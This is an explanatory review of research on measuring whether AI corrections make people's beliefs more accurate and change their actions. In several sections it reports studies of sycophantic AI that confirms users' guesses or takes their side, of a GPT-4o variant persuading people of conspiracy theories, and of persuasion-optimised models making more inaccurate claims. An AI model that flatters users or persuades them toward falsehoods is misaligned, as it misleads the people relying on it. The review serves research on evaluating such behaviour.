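"Much the same" is a loose standard here. With about 130 people in most conditions, each comparison with Baseline had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 to 7 points, which is more than half of the Baseline drop. A change that removed a third of the effect would probably have gone unnoticed. The result for the Overt condition is the least certain. Telling people about the AI's aim reduced the drop by an estimated 1.8 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of 6.1 points to an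 increase of 2.5. Costello and colleagues calculate a probability of at least 97% that each of the six conditions kept half or more of the Baseline effect. So none of these features is responsible for most of the effect, but we can't tell from this experiment whether they matter a little.

It also had no control group. All the drops in the table are pre/post changes, and part of each drop might have happened without any argument from the AI.

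### Study 2: the same slider after a chat about pets

The second experiment, with 903 participants and GPT-5.2, added a control group. Like the other participants, its members named and rated a conspiracy theory, but they then talked to the AI about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats or dogs make better companions. The researchers assigned these topics at random so that the result wouldn't depend on any one of them. They instructed the AI to keep the medical and firefighter conversations away from conspiracy theories and politics.

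In the Baseline condition, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, a drop of 14.6 points. In the control group it fell from 80.6 to 79.2, a drop of 1.4. The treatment effect is therefore

14.6 − 1.4 = 13.2 points.

The regression also gives 13.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4 to 16.0. Comparing only the second ratings gives 79.2 − 65.9 = 13.3. The three methods give similar results because random assignment gave the groups almost identical starting averages. In a small pilot study, their results could easily differ.

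A third condition replaced the conversation with a single message that addressed the participant's reasons. Belief fell by 11.8 points, 10.4 more than in the control group. That is an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect (plausible range 58% to 101%). This may be the paper's most useful result for AI assistants, because an assistant that disputes a passing remark will rarely have three rounds to make its case.

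An average of 65.9 is still on the believing side of the scale. Among people who began above 50, 23.1% were below 50 after the full conversation, compared with 1.5% of the control group. The researchers excluded people who began at exactly 50 from this count because a one-point drop would have put them below it.

The 13.2 points are the effect of arguing about the theory with an AI rather than chatting about something else. A company that wants to know whether its assistant's pushback works needs a closer comparison. In the sunspot example, the control group should get the same reply without the sentence about sunspots. If the control group had an unrelated chat, the company would attribute any effect of the reading list to the correction.

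### People who leave before the second rating

Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but attrition, the loss of participants during the study, can make them differ. Someone who resents the AI's arguments might quit halfway through. If enough people do that, those who remain will be more persuadable, and the correction will look more effective than it is. Attrition does the most harm when its rate differs between groups.

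The dropout rate differed between groups in the second experiment. Of the people who started the exchange, 5.08% of the Baseline group (18 of 354) never gave a second rating, compared with 0.82% of the single-message group (3 of 367) and 2.40% of the control group (5 of 208). Differences this large would rarely arise by chance. A technical fault is part of the explanation, as eight of the 26 dropouts left after it stopped the AI's first message from appearing. But even without the people who had that fault, the Baseline group still had the highest rate, at 3.72%.

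Costello and colleagues checked how much the 26 dropouts mattered by putting them back into the analysis and giving each a second rating equal to their first, as if the exchange had not changed their belief. The effect of the full conversation fell from 13.2 to 12.5 points, and the effect of the single message stayed at 10.3.

The check is cautious, but it doesn't cover the worst case, because some of the people who left may have believed the theory more firmly than before. If all the dropouts had started at 80, the 18 in the Baseline group had gone up to 100, and the five in the control group had gone down to 0, the treatment effect would still be about 9.5 points by a rough calculation. Attrition of 5% can't explain away an effect this large, though it could explain away the two or three points that a study of milder corrections might find.

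### Beliefs that fade without a correction

The control group also guards against regression to the mean, the tendency of people chosen for extreme ratings to give less extreme ones when asked again. Ratings wobble for reasons that have nothing to do with evidence. A study that admits only people with high ratings will catch many of them at a high point of the wobble, and on average they will come down by themselves. If the ratings are equally spread out on both occasions, then

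expected second rating = average + r × (first rating − average),

where r is the correlation between the two ratings. With an average of 50 and an r of 0.6, someone who first gives 90 will on average give 74 the next time. That is a fall of 16 points, more than the entire effect in *Just the Facts*, and no one has corrected anything.

Graham showed that falls of this size happen with real survey questions. People who said they were 100% certain of a false answer gave it an average probability of only about 75% in a follow-up survey, while those who were 100% certain of a correct answer still gave it about 95%. In two surveys on political controversies, such as whether Barack Obama had ever released his birth certificate, people who answered wrongly gave their answer a probability of 74% at first and 55% months later, little better than chance. Graham concludes that surveys generally fail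 to find firmly held false beliefs. In his view, people who claim to be certain of a wrong answer are usually making a "miseducated" guess by reasoning mistakenly on the spot, and people who are less certain are guessing almost blindly.

Belief in the control group of *Just the Facts* fell by only 1.4 points, perhaps because its members had named the theory themselves and written down their reasons for believing it, whereas Graham's respondents answered true-or-false questions put to them. Participants in the control group also gave their second rating soon after the first, when many would have remembered it. This short delay is probably not the whole explanation, because Graham found the same pattern using a second measure of belief within a single survey.

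Belief in a false claim can also rise without a correction. Swire-Thompson and colleagues did not select participants for their existing beliefs, and over three weeks the control group came to believe the false statements slightly more. This was probably the illusory truth effect, in which people find a claim more plausible when they have seen it before. Looking only at the corrected group would have underestimated the correction's effect in that study, but overestimated it among Graham's respondents. An evaluator therefore can't subtract the 1.4 points found in *Just the Facts* from another study's result.

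### Thousands of visitors and no control group

After their 2024 study, Costello, Pennycook and Rand opened a website, debunkbot.com, where anyone could name a conspiracy theory, rate their belief in it, argue with an AI and rate their belief again. By January 2025 the site had drawn more than 30,000 visitors, though most did not finish. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) covers those who finished and agreed to share their answers. Belief fell for 61% of them, stayed the same for 23% and rose for 17%.

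The site assigned nobody to a control group, so there is no way to know how many of the 61% would have given a lower number anyway, however large the sample. The AI may therefore have corrected fewer than 61% of these people.

The individual ratings are also hard to interpret. The most common pattern, at 9%, was to rate the theory at 100 both before and after. Some of these people may have been immovable believers, and some were surely joking, since the site's theories included one that birds aren't real. Another 6% gave a rating of 0 both times, so they had no belief to correct. A further 3% gave 50 both times, but they may have just clicked through, because the slider started at 50. Dollman suggests that surveys should ask anyone who stays at 100 why their rating didn't change. The first experiment in *Just the Facts* did something similar by asking everyone whose rating had not fallen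 why the AI had failed to persuade them.

The visitors were also unusual. 68% identified as Democrats or leaned that way, and more reported having a doctorate than only a high school diploma. About a third asked the researchers not to use their data, and Dollman points out that people this suspicious are the ones a researcher of conspiracy theories would most like to study. The site invited visitors to "test your beliefs against an AI", which makes the exchange a contest that they win by not changing their minds.

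Dollman kept people whose first rating was below 50, a choice other researchers could consider. Going from 40 to 20 halves a belief just as going from 80 to 40 does, and a person who gives a flat earth a 40% chance is badly wrong even without "believing" in it. A cut-off at 50 makes sense for a study of believers, but an evaluation of an AI assistant would do better to include everyone who made the mistake, since a user can act on a false figure they only half believe.

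### Noisy items and false backfires

The 17% whose belief rose are not proof that corrections backfire, because ratings also rise without a correction. In two experiments by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, correcting people made such increases less common. In the first, an average of 12.7% of corrected people raised their rating of a false statement by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 24.0% of people who had received no correction. The second experiment, which unlike the first assigned people to the groups at random, had the same result.

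Statements seemed to backfire more often when they were less reliable, meaning that the control group's first and second ratings of them agreed less closely. Reliability accounted for 37% of the variation in apparent backfire rates between statements in the first experiment and 53% in the second. In the second experiment, unfamiliar statements also seemed to backfire more often, but they tended to be less reliable, so the effects of familiarity and reliability are hard to separate. The importance people gave a statement made no detectable difference. The claim that Marmite is primarily made of meat was one of the few that came close to backfiring overall, presumably because most Americans have no settled view on Marmite and rate the claim differently each time.

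Asking several questions about the same belief and averaging the answers reduces this noise. Swire-Thompson and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and found that 81% of the reported backfires came from single-question measures. *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, a replication of a study that had reported a backfire, switched to multi-question measures for this reason.

*Just the Facts* measures belief with a single question. Random noise in the answers makes the headline result less precise but doesn't bias it, because the noise affects both groups alike and averages out over hundreds of people. The noise matters more when a researcher wants to say which individuals changed their minds, or whether a correction backfired for some small subgroup. For the sunspot student, a second item such as "The sunspot cycle lasts about eleven years" would be easy to add, and would also show whether the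 student had learned the right figure or only come to doubt the wrong one.

### Answers that people do not mean

Many participants will have guessed what the researcher hopes to see by the time they use the same slider again, and some will answer accordingly. Researchers usually guard against such demand effects by obscuring the study's purpose. Costello and colleagues told most participants that the study was about how humans and AI "can engage around complicated topics" and that the AI was neutral. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, recruited volunteers with a description that was true but broader than its hypothesis. The search-term task in *Pushback in a Haystack* goes further by giving participants something else to do.

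Disguising a study's purpose may be less necessary than researchers tend to assume. *Can Humans Detect AI?* cites a test by Mummolo and Peterson with more than 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the experiments' effects. It also cites Corneille and Lush, who point out that to skew results towards the hypothesis, participants have to guess it, want to go along with it and know which answers would support it. In the Overt condition of *Just the Facts*, everyone knew the AI's aim, yet belief fell slightly less than in Baseline.

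That result is reassuring but not decisive, because knowing that someone wants to persuade you can also put you on your guard. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) randomly gave some participants a warning before they talked to a persuasive AI, and in one study told a further group about that AI's specific motives. As the title indicates, such warnings can make people harder to persuade. In the Overt condition, some participants may have become more obliging and others more wary, leaving the average unchanged.

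The No Facts condition is better evidence. The AI tried just as plainly to change people's minds as in Baseline and told them that the theory was false, so anyone eager to please had the same reason to move the slider. Belief fell by 3.8 points, and the control group in the second experiment suggests that it would have fallen by one or two points anyway. Eagerness to please can therefore explain only a small part of the 10.9-point fall in Baseline, unless people feel obliged to give way only to an AI that has made a decent case. The 2024 study found that the effect was still there two months later, which also suggests that eagerness to please was not the main cause.

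Other people give answers they don't mean, perhaps because they are joking, protecting their party or hurrying to the end. Offering money can make them take the question seriously. Carlson and Hill, in *Experimental Measurement of Misperception in Political Beliefs*, attached a small payment to each response to encourage accuracy. Graham used a series of bets with prizes of up to $100. Respondents chose between a ticket that would win if their answer was right and a ticket with a fixed chance of winning, such as 8 in 10. Someone who bets on their answer when the alternative is 8 in 10, but switches when it is 9 in 10, is between 80% and 90% sure. False beliefs were still much less stable than true ones when people had money at stake, so joking and party loyalty were not the main cause of the instability.

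Bets work less well for measuring a correction. The researcher has to decide which answer wins, and a person who suspects a cover-up may bet on the official story without believing it. After the exchange, the corrected group also has a hint that the control group lacks, because the AI has just told them which answer the researcher is likely to pay for. An evaluator could use bets only for the first rating, to check that people believed the falsehood before the exchange.

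People also tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* documents this for answers such as "true", "agree" and "yes". Turning every belief into an assertion and asking how true it is may produce the same bias, though probably less with a slider that has "uncertain" in the middle than with a choice between true and false. If the bias raises the ratings before and after the exchange equally in both groups, it cancels out of the treatment effect. The study would still include some people who, because of the bias, were recorded as holding a belief they never held. Wording half of the statements so that the accurate answer is "true" would help identify them.

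## Separating more accurate beliefs from mere persuasion

Even when people answer honestly, a change in their belief ratings shows only that the AI influenced them, not that their beliefs became more accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to an AI that argued against the theory or one that argued for it. In the first of four experiments, which used a version of GPT-4o with almost no safeguards, the debunking AI lowered belief by 12.1 points and the promoting AI raised it by 13.6. The difference in size could easily be due to chance. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so the promoting AI mostly made people's beliefs less accurate. Yet it would score as highly as the debunking AI on a measure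 of movement towards the AI's position. Asking participants for their opinion of the AI would not have revealed the problem either, because they found the promoting AI's arguments stronger.

### Scoring accuracy instead of movement

A researcher who knows whether a statement is true can score each rating by its distance from the truth. The usual method is the Brier score, or squared error:

Brier score = (rating / 100 − truth)²

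A true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0, and lower scores are better. A perfect rating scores 0, complete certainty in the wrong answer scores 1, and a rating of 50 scores 0.25 whether the statement is true or false. Suppose someone's rating falls from 80 to 65 after talking to an AI.

| The statement is | Score at 80 | Score at 65 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0.64 | 0.42 | Better by 0.22 |
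| True | 0.04 | 0.12 | Worse by 0.08 |

The pre/post change is 15 points in both rows, so it cannot tell them apart.

The Brier score uses squared distance because this rewards people for stating what they really think. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) defines a proper scoring rule as one that gives the best expected score to a confidence level that matches the true probability. Suppose a statement has a 70% chance of being true and a student rates its probability as q. The expected Brier score is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is lowest (best) when q is 0.7. With plain distance, the expected score would be 0.7 − 0.4q, so the student would do best by claiming to be 100% sure.

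Squaring also gives more weight to confident errors. When belief in a false statement falls from 95 to 80, the score improves by 0.26. A fall from 55 to 40 improves it by only 0.14, even though it crosses the midpoint from belief to disbelief. An evaluator who cares whether people end up believing the statement should therefore still count belief switches.

Researchers have to score each person before averaging. If half of a group rates a false statement at 100 and the other half at 0, the average rating is 50, which would give a Brier score of 0.25, but the average of the individual Brier scores is 0.5. Researchers can then calculate the treatment effect from the individual scores in the usual way.

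Always answering 50 gives a mean squared error of 0.25, which is a useful baseline that people do not always beat. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation, the median participant's initial beliefs had an error of 0.267.

### Why a test needs true statements

As in response grading, the test must include true statements, because otherwise an assistant that made people doubt everything would do well. Suppose a student rates ten statements at 80, five of them false, and the assistant persuades the student to lower every rating to 65. The scores on the false statements improve, and so does the average over all ten, from 0.34 to 0.27, because rating statements at 80 when only half are true is overconfident. But the student is no better at telling true from false. Evaluators should therefore report results for true and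 false statements separately, or report the average rating of the true ones minus that of the false ones, which is zero for this student both before and after.

The reader experiment in *Pushback in a Haystack* used only false statements, so it can't show whether explicit refutation would also have made people less likely to believe true ones.

### When the AI is always right

A test also needs cases where the AI is wrong. Otherwise, a user who accepts whatever the AI writes will get a perfect score. An experiment by Wu and colleagues shows why a rise in accuracy is hard to interpret without such cases. Each participant judged a set of claims, half of them factual and half opinions. The AI was always right about the factual claims, though participants didn't know this, and their accuracy rose from 63.3% to 80.0% after they read its responses. On the opinions, the AI supported the participant's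 view half the time and opposed it otherwise, and agreement with the AI rose from 50.0% to 65.2%. So agreement rose by almost as much on claims with no right answer (15.2 percentage points) as on claims with one (16.7).

Participants initially disagreed with the AI on 36.7% of the factual claims, and that share fell by nearly half. Disagreement on opinions started higher and fell by about 30%. People were therefore more willing to drop their disagreement over factual claims than over opinions, but some of the gain in accuracy probably came from a general readiness to agree.

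Wu and colleagues sorted all the responses, on facts and opinions together, into five kinds:

| What the person did | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Flipped to the AI's side | 21.0% |
| Already agreed with the AI and became surer | 28.7% |
| Still disagreed with the AI but became less sure | 9.0% |
| Did not change their rating | 22.1% |
| Moved away from the AI's position | 19.3% |

In 37.7% of responses, people moved towards the AI without switching sides, so counting only switches would miss these shifts. The most common result was that people who already agreed with the AI became more certain. Whether this made their beliefs more or less accurate depends on whether the AI was right.

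Tone mattered too. The researchers rewrote each response to sound hesitant, neutral or very sure, without changing its content. On average, people moved 10.6 points towards the hesitant AI, 15.6 towards the neutral one and 13.2 towards the very sure one. In the fact-checking task, a more persuasive tone counts as an improvement because the AI is right, but the same tone would presumably help a wrong answer just as much.

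### Four cases and two rates

Research on reliance, which studies when people follow AI advice, has a standard way of including the AI's mistakes. People answer a question alone, see the AI's answer, and then answer again. The user may be right or wrong at first, and so may the AI, which gives four cases. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built two rates on them:

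relative AI reliance = wrong users who adopt correct advice / all wrong users who receive correct advice

relative self-reliance = right users who keep their answer against wrong advice / all right users who receive wrong advice

Both rates would ideally be 100%. They leave out cases where the user and the AI were both right or both wrong. If someone's first answer, the advice and the final answer are all the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), the older practice counts people as relying appropriately when they were right all along and received correct advice, which credits the AI for answers it did not change.

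A recent medical study provides a worked example. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians answered alone, read an answer with sources from an AI system called CORA, and could then revise. Their 736 first answers divide up as follows:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
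|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 | 48 |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 | 44 |

Physicians received correct advice after 171 wrong answers and changed 110 of them to the right one, so relative AI reliance was 64.3%. They received wrong advice after 48 right answers and kept 31 of them, so relative self-reliance was 64.6%. The second figure is much less certain (95% confidence interval 51% to 78%) because CORA was seldom wrong when the physician was right. As models improve, researchers will need to either use more questions or deliberately select ones the AI gets wrong. For example, Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was 86% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, but chose reviews on which it was right only half the time.

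For pushback, the two rates measure how often users accept a justified correction and how often they resist a mistaken one. Neither rate covers the 44 cases where both user and assistant were wrong, which would include any in which the assistant went along with a false premise. An assistant that pushed back only on the most obvious errors might score very well on both rates while leaving most errors uncorrected. An evaluator should therefore also report how many wrong users received a correct answer (171 of 215 here, or 80%) and how many ended up right (110 of 215, or 51%).

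Counting only accepted corrections can make convincing sources look purely beneficial. When physicians thought that at least one of CORA's sources supported its answer, they adopted correct advice 76.9% of the time, compared with 34.0% when they thought none did. But they resisted wrong advice only 34.8% of the time (8 of 23 cases) when they saw support, compared with 92.0% (23 of 25) when they saw none. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so some may have seen support because they already found the answer convincing.

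Explanations raise the same problem. In the hotel-review experiment, highlighting the words that had influenced the AI increased relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%. Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Schemmer and colleagues took this as a sign that people had not simply become more obedient. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) interprets a similar result more cautiously. Explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but their effect on how often people followed the AI did not measurably differ between correct and incorrect advice. If an AI is usually right, people can score better just by following it more often.

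High self-reliance isn't always desirable either. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a statistical basis, and separates how often people follow advice from how well they can tell good advice from bad. In the dermatology study, either the physician or CORA, but not both, was right in 219 cases. CORA was right in 78% of these, and the physicians ended up right in 64%. They would have done better by always following CORA, although their self-reliance would then have been zero. Across all the questions, CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time and the physicians using it 82.6%. Chanda and colleagues consider the two reliance rates high enough to count as appropriate reliance, but Schemmer and colleagues reserve that term for cases where people using the AI do better than either the people or the AI alone.

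### Surer and no closer to the truth

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives the clearest example of people becoming more certain without becoming more accurate, in an experiment where the AI didn't need to state anything false. The paper begins with a mathematical argument about a perfectly rational user who sees some evidence, forms a hypothesis and tells the AI about it. The AI then offers examples chosen to fit the hypothesis, and the user mistakes them for independent evidence.

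Suppose someone is trying to work out a rule for sequences of three numbers, and only two rules are possible: "any even numbers", which is the true rule, and "even numbers that go up by two". Suppose also that 100 sequences fit the true rule, that ten of these fit the narrow one as well, and that everyone initially gives each rule a 50% chance. A person who guesses the narrow rule says so, and the AI replies with 8-10-12. If the AI were picking at random from the sequences that fit the real rule, that example would have a 1 in 10 chance under the narrow rule and a 1 in 100 chance under the broad one. By Bayes' rule, the person's belief in the narrow rule should rise to

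0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01) ≈ 91%.

The reasoning is sound, but the AI chose the example because of the guess, so it is no evidence for the guess.

People who guess the broad rule get a sequence from all 100. Nine times out of ten it rules out the narrow rule, so their average belief in that rule falls to about 9%. If half the people make each guess, the average across everyone is still 50%. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds in general:

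average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀),

where h is any hypothesis, d₀ the original evidence and d₁ the AI's example. The group as a whole learns nothing, while each person tends to become surer of whatever they guessed first. If the AI ignored the guesses and picked at random from the sequences that fit the true rule, everyone's average belief in the narrow rule would fall to 9%.

To test this, the researchers recruited 557 people for a version of a classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. They did this three times, with a new sequence from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 before the second and third guesses. The true rule was that all three numbers must be even. The table shows four of the five conditions:

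| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In the fifth condition, the AI had instructions to praise the participant's thinking but none about choosing sequences, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one instructed to confirm every guess. Its users became more confident, although about 94% of them were wrong at the end. A fact-checker looking for false statements could have passed every confirming sequence, since 8-10-12, for example, does fit the rule.

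The condition most like pushback, in which the AI contradicted people's guesses, made them less confident, as a correction should. They discovered the rule more often than people in the confirming condition (14.1% against 8.4%), but the difference was not statistically significant, possibly because a counterexample can refute a guess without pointing to the answer. After seeing 2-8-14, someone who had guessed "goes up by two" could move on to "even numbers in increasing order" and still be wrong, which a test that measured only the fall in confidence would not detect.

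The confidence figures may mislead because participants rated whatever rule they had in mind at the time. Someone who rated "goes up by two" at 80, then switched to "all even" and rated it at 60, would count as 20 points less confident despite having found the answer. Attrition was also uneven, with 16.1% of the random-sequence group giving no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the confirming group. But even if a sixth of the random-sequence group had left and none of them would have found the rule, the group's discovery rate would still be around 25%, about four times the ordinary chatbot's. It is less clear whether the result carries over to beliefs people care about, since this was a five-minute number puzzle with nothing at stake.

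### Training a model to change beliefs

Belief change is a convenient training reward. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to persuade listeners simulated by language models. After each reply, they measured how strongly the listener leaned towards "yes" on three questions, such as whether it was becoming more open to the proposal. The reward depended partly on the increase since the previous turn and partly on whether the listener finally accepted. Full acceptance reached 52.5%, compared with 25.8% for the best model without this training. The reward did not depend on whether the proposal was true or good for the listener. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) also defines its reward directly from persuasion gains.

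Evidence from real people suggests that this kind of optimisation reduces accuracy. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. They used 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's political opinion, then had chatbots generate at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one with the highest prediction. With open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. They estimated that 29.7% of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive set-ups they tested, compared with 16.0% on average.

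The inaccuracy was probably a side effect. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models persuaded people by making more factual claims, and those that made more also tended to get more of them wrong. This is consistent with the weak effect that Costello and colleagues found in *Just the Facts* when the AI had to argue without evidence. A company could therefore train its assistant to give more effective corrections and unintentionally make it less truthful.

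The obvious remedy is to reward accuracy instead. For the fall from 80 to 65, a reward based on the Brier score would give the model 0.22 if the statement was false and take away 0.08 if it was true. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) describes training that rewards a model according to how accurate a reader's forecasts are after reading its text. People or full simulations would be too slow, so training uses a neural network in place of the reader. The method also penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting point, so that it doesn't learn to exploit quirks of that network. This reduces the risk of optimising for the wrong thing but doesn't eliminate it.

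Accuracy scoring removes the incentive to persuade people of falsehoods if the training includes true statements and the answer key is right. It can't help with questions that have no agreed answer, such as gun control. It also rewards a model for leading people to a true conclusion with invented evidence, since only the final belief counts.

Checking the model's claims would deal with the invented evidence. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief in the conspiracy theories it promoted by 4.6 points, about two-thirds less than without that instruction, and still lowered belief by 11.0 points when debunking. The promoting effect shrank partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. But it could still mislead people by selecting true facts. Even in the quarter of these promoting conversations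 with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 5.1 points. Checking individual claims would miss this, but scoring the accuracy of people's resulting beliefs would penalize it, so a training reward would need both.

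## Measuring whether people act on the correction

A more accurate belief doesn't always change what someone does. A student who now believes the sunspot cycle lasts eleven years might still write "a hundred years" in the exam because their revision notes say so. People can also act on a correction without believing it. A user might let the assistant book the earlier train because agreeing is quicker than arguing.

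Researchers have five main ways of measuring action. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Measure | How to collect it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stated intention | Ask people right after the exchange what they will do | Promises cost nothing, and people don't keep all of them |
| Self-reported action | Ask people days or weeks later what they did | People forget, exaggerate, or count things they would have done anyway |
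| Choice with money at stake | Offer a decision that affects what people are paid | The stakes are usually small and the decision artificial |
| Recorded action | Use bookings, prescriptions, edits or other logs | The log may miss the action that matters, and a change may not be an improvement |
| Result | Measure the exam mark, the money or the state of health | Many other things affect it, so the correction's effect is hard to detect |

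Measures further down the table are closer to the correction's purpose, but that does not make up for a poor study design. A randomised study of intentions can be better evidence than a log of real purchases with no control group.

Most of the research on these measures concerns advice in general, which is probably easier to follow than a correction. People who ask for advice often have no firm plan yet, while people who are corrected have to give up a belief or plan that they may not have asked anyone to comment on. It is also harder to tell whether a correction has worked. People can be counted as following advice if they do what the AI recommended, but a correction has made a difference only if the person would otherwise have gone ahead with the mistake.

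### What people say they will do

Intentions are the easiest to measure, since a researcher only has to add a question or two to the end of a session. Cheng and colleagues tested how often 11 models sided with users, then ran three experiments with 2,405 people on how this affects users. An earlier version of the paper describes two experiments, with 1,604 people, in more detail. In one, 804 people read about a dispute in which online commenters had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either took the narrator's side or agreed with the commenters, and answered questions as if they were the narrator. In the other, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with an AI that was either sycophantic or not.

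Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows how ratings differed between people given the sycophantic AI and people given the other one.

| | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.45 points lower (28%) |
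| Their own conflict | 1.04 points higher (25%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

The effect on willingness to repair was about three times as large in imagined disputes as in recalled ones. It may be easier to promise or refuse an apology on behalf of a fictional person. But the researchers also chose imagined disputes in which the narrator was clearly wrong, while asking people to recall ambiguous ones from their own lives. Either way, an evaluator shouldn't expect an effect on imagined intentions to carry over in full to real ones.

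Like the reader experiment in *Pushback in a Haystack*, these two experiments had no neutral group, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from disagreement.

The researchers also did not check whether anyone apologised. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* says that asking agreeable chatbots for advice "can change your behavior", which goes further than the evidence. A vague intention is also hard to check later. "Will you phone your sister this week?" would be a better question than "How willing are you to repair the relationship?", because the researcher can ask a week later whether the participant called.

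### What people say they did

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) followed up with participants to ask whether they had taken an AI's advice. Most of the researchers worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They recruited 2,302 people in the UK, most of whom spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. A control group talked to it about hobbies. About 95% of the participants came back two to three weeks later, and 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem reported following the AI's advice.

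In the control group, 59.5% also reported following the chatbot's suggestions, which were about hobbies. The two groups were therefore reporting on different actions. Someone given personal advice may have spoken to their manager, while someone in the control group may have tried a new board game. The 16-point difference shows that people reported following personal advice more often than hobby advice. It doesn't show that the advice changed the behaviour of 16% of people, because we don't know how many would have spoken to their manager anyway.

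Asking people about a specific action is better than asking "Did you follow the advice?", which makes no sense to those who received no advice and so can't be used with a comparison group. If an assistant has corrected people who thought smoke alarms need testing only once a year, the evaluator can ask everyone, including those who didn't get the correction, whether they tested their alarm in the past month. The evaluator could also ask for a photograph or a receipt where one exists, since people may misremember or give the answer that makes them look good.

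A comparison within the advice group is more informative than the headline figure. The researchers gave the chatbot access to the personal details of randomly chosen participants, and this raised reported advice-following from 73.6% to 77.7%. Participants with and without this access had all discussed a personal problem and answered the same question, so any exaggeration probably affected both figures about equally.

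The trial also measured well-being. Right after the conversation, it was slightly lower in people who had discussed a personal problem than in people who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up there was no detectable difference. In both groups, people who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who said they hadn't, so the greater improvement may not be a benefit of following the advice. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow suggestions and to feel better.

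The same problem would arise with corrections. People who accept a correction may be more careful or better informed than people who ignore it, so they might have done better even without it. Researchers therefore need to compare everyone who was assigned the correction, whether or not they accepted it, with everyone who wasn't.

### Choices with money at stake

Researchers can avoid relying on participants' memories by giving them a decision during the study and paying them according to their choice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97. Before the draw, participants decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

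People rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations. But they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Asking users how convincing they found a reply is therefore a poor substitute for observing what they do.

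The study doesn't rule out an effect of the advice. Its 572 participants included the human advisers, and only about 420 people made a donation decision. By a rough calculation from the reported statistics, the AI could have lowered donations by as much as £10 or raised them by about £1. People who received advice had first stated a provisional amount, which may have made them reluctant to change it. A lottery prize is also a weak incentive, because most people who promise part of it will never have to pay.

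The experiment is even less informative about corrections, because the AI hardly ever disagreed with anyone. It affirmed the user's choice in 87% of conversations and openly challenged it in none, while the human advisers affirmed it in 47% and challenged it in 3%. Yet when the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. An evaluator who had only asked the model for its opinion would have badly misjudged what it told users.

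In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much people changed their investment choices after seeing AI advice. They asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide an imaginary pension balance among eleven investment products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Half were then randomly assigned to see a risky AI-generated portfolio and half a cautious one, and all could revise their own.

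There was no group without advice, but the researchers didn't need one for their main result. They placed every final portfolio on a scale where 0 is the cautious recommendation and 1 is the risky one, and calculated

pass-through = average position after risky advice − average position after cautious advice.

The measure would be 1 if everyone copied the recommendation and about 0 if everyone ignored it. It was roughly 0.37. Some people would have revised their portfolios on a second look anyway, but that should affect both groups equally and cancel out.

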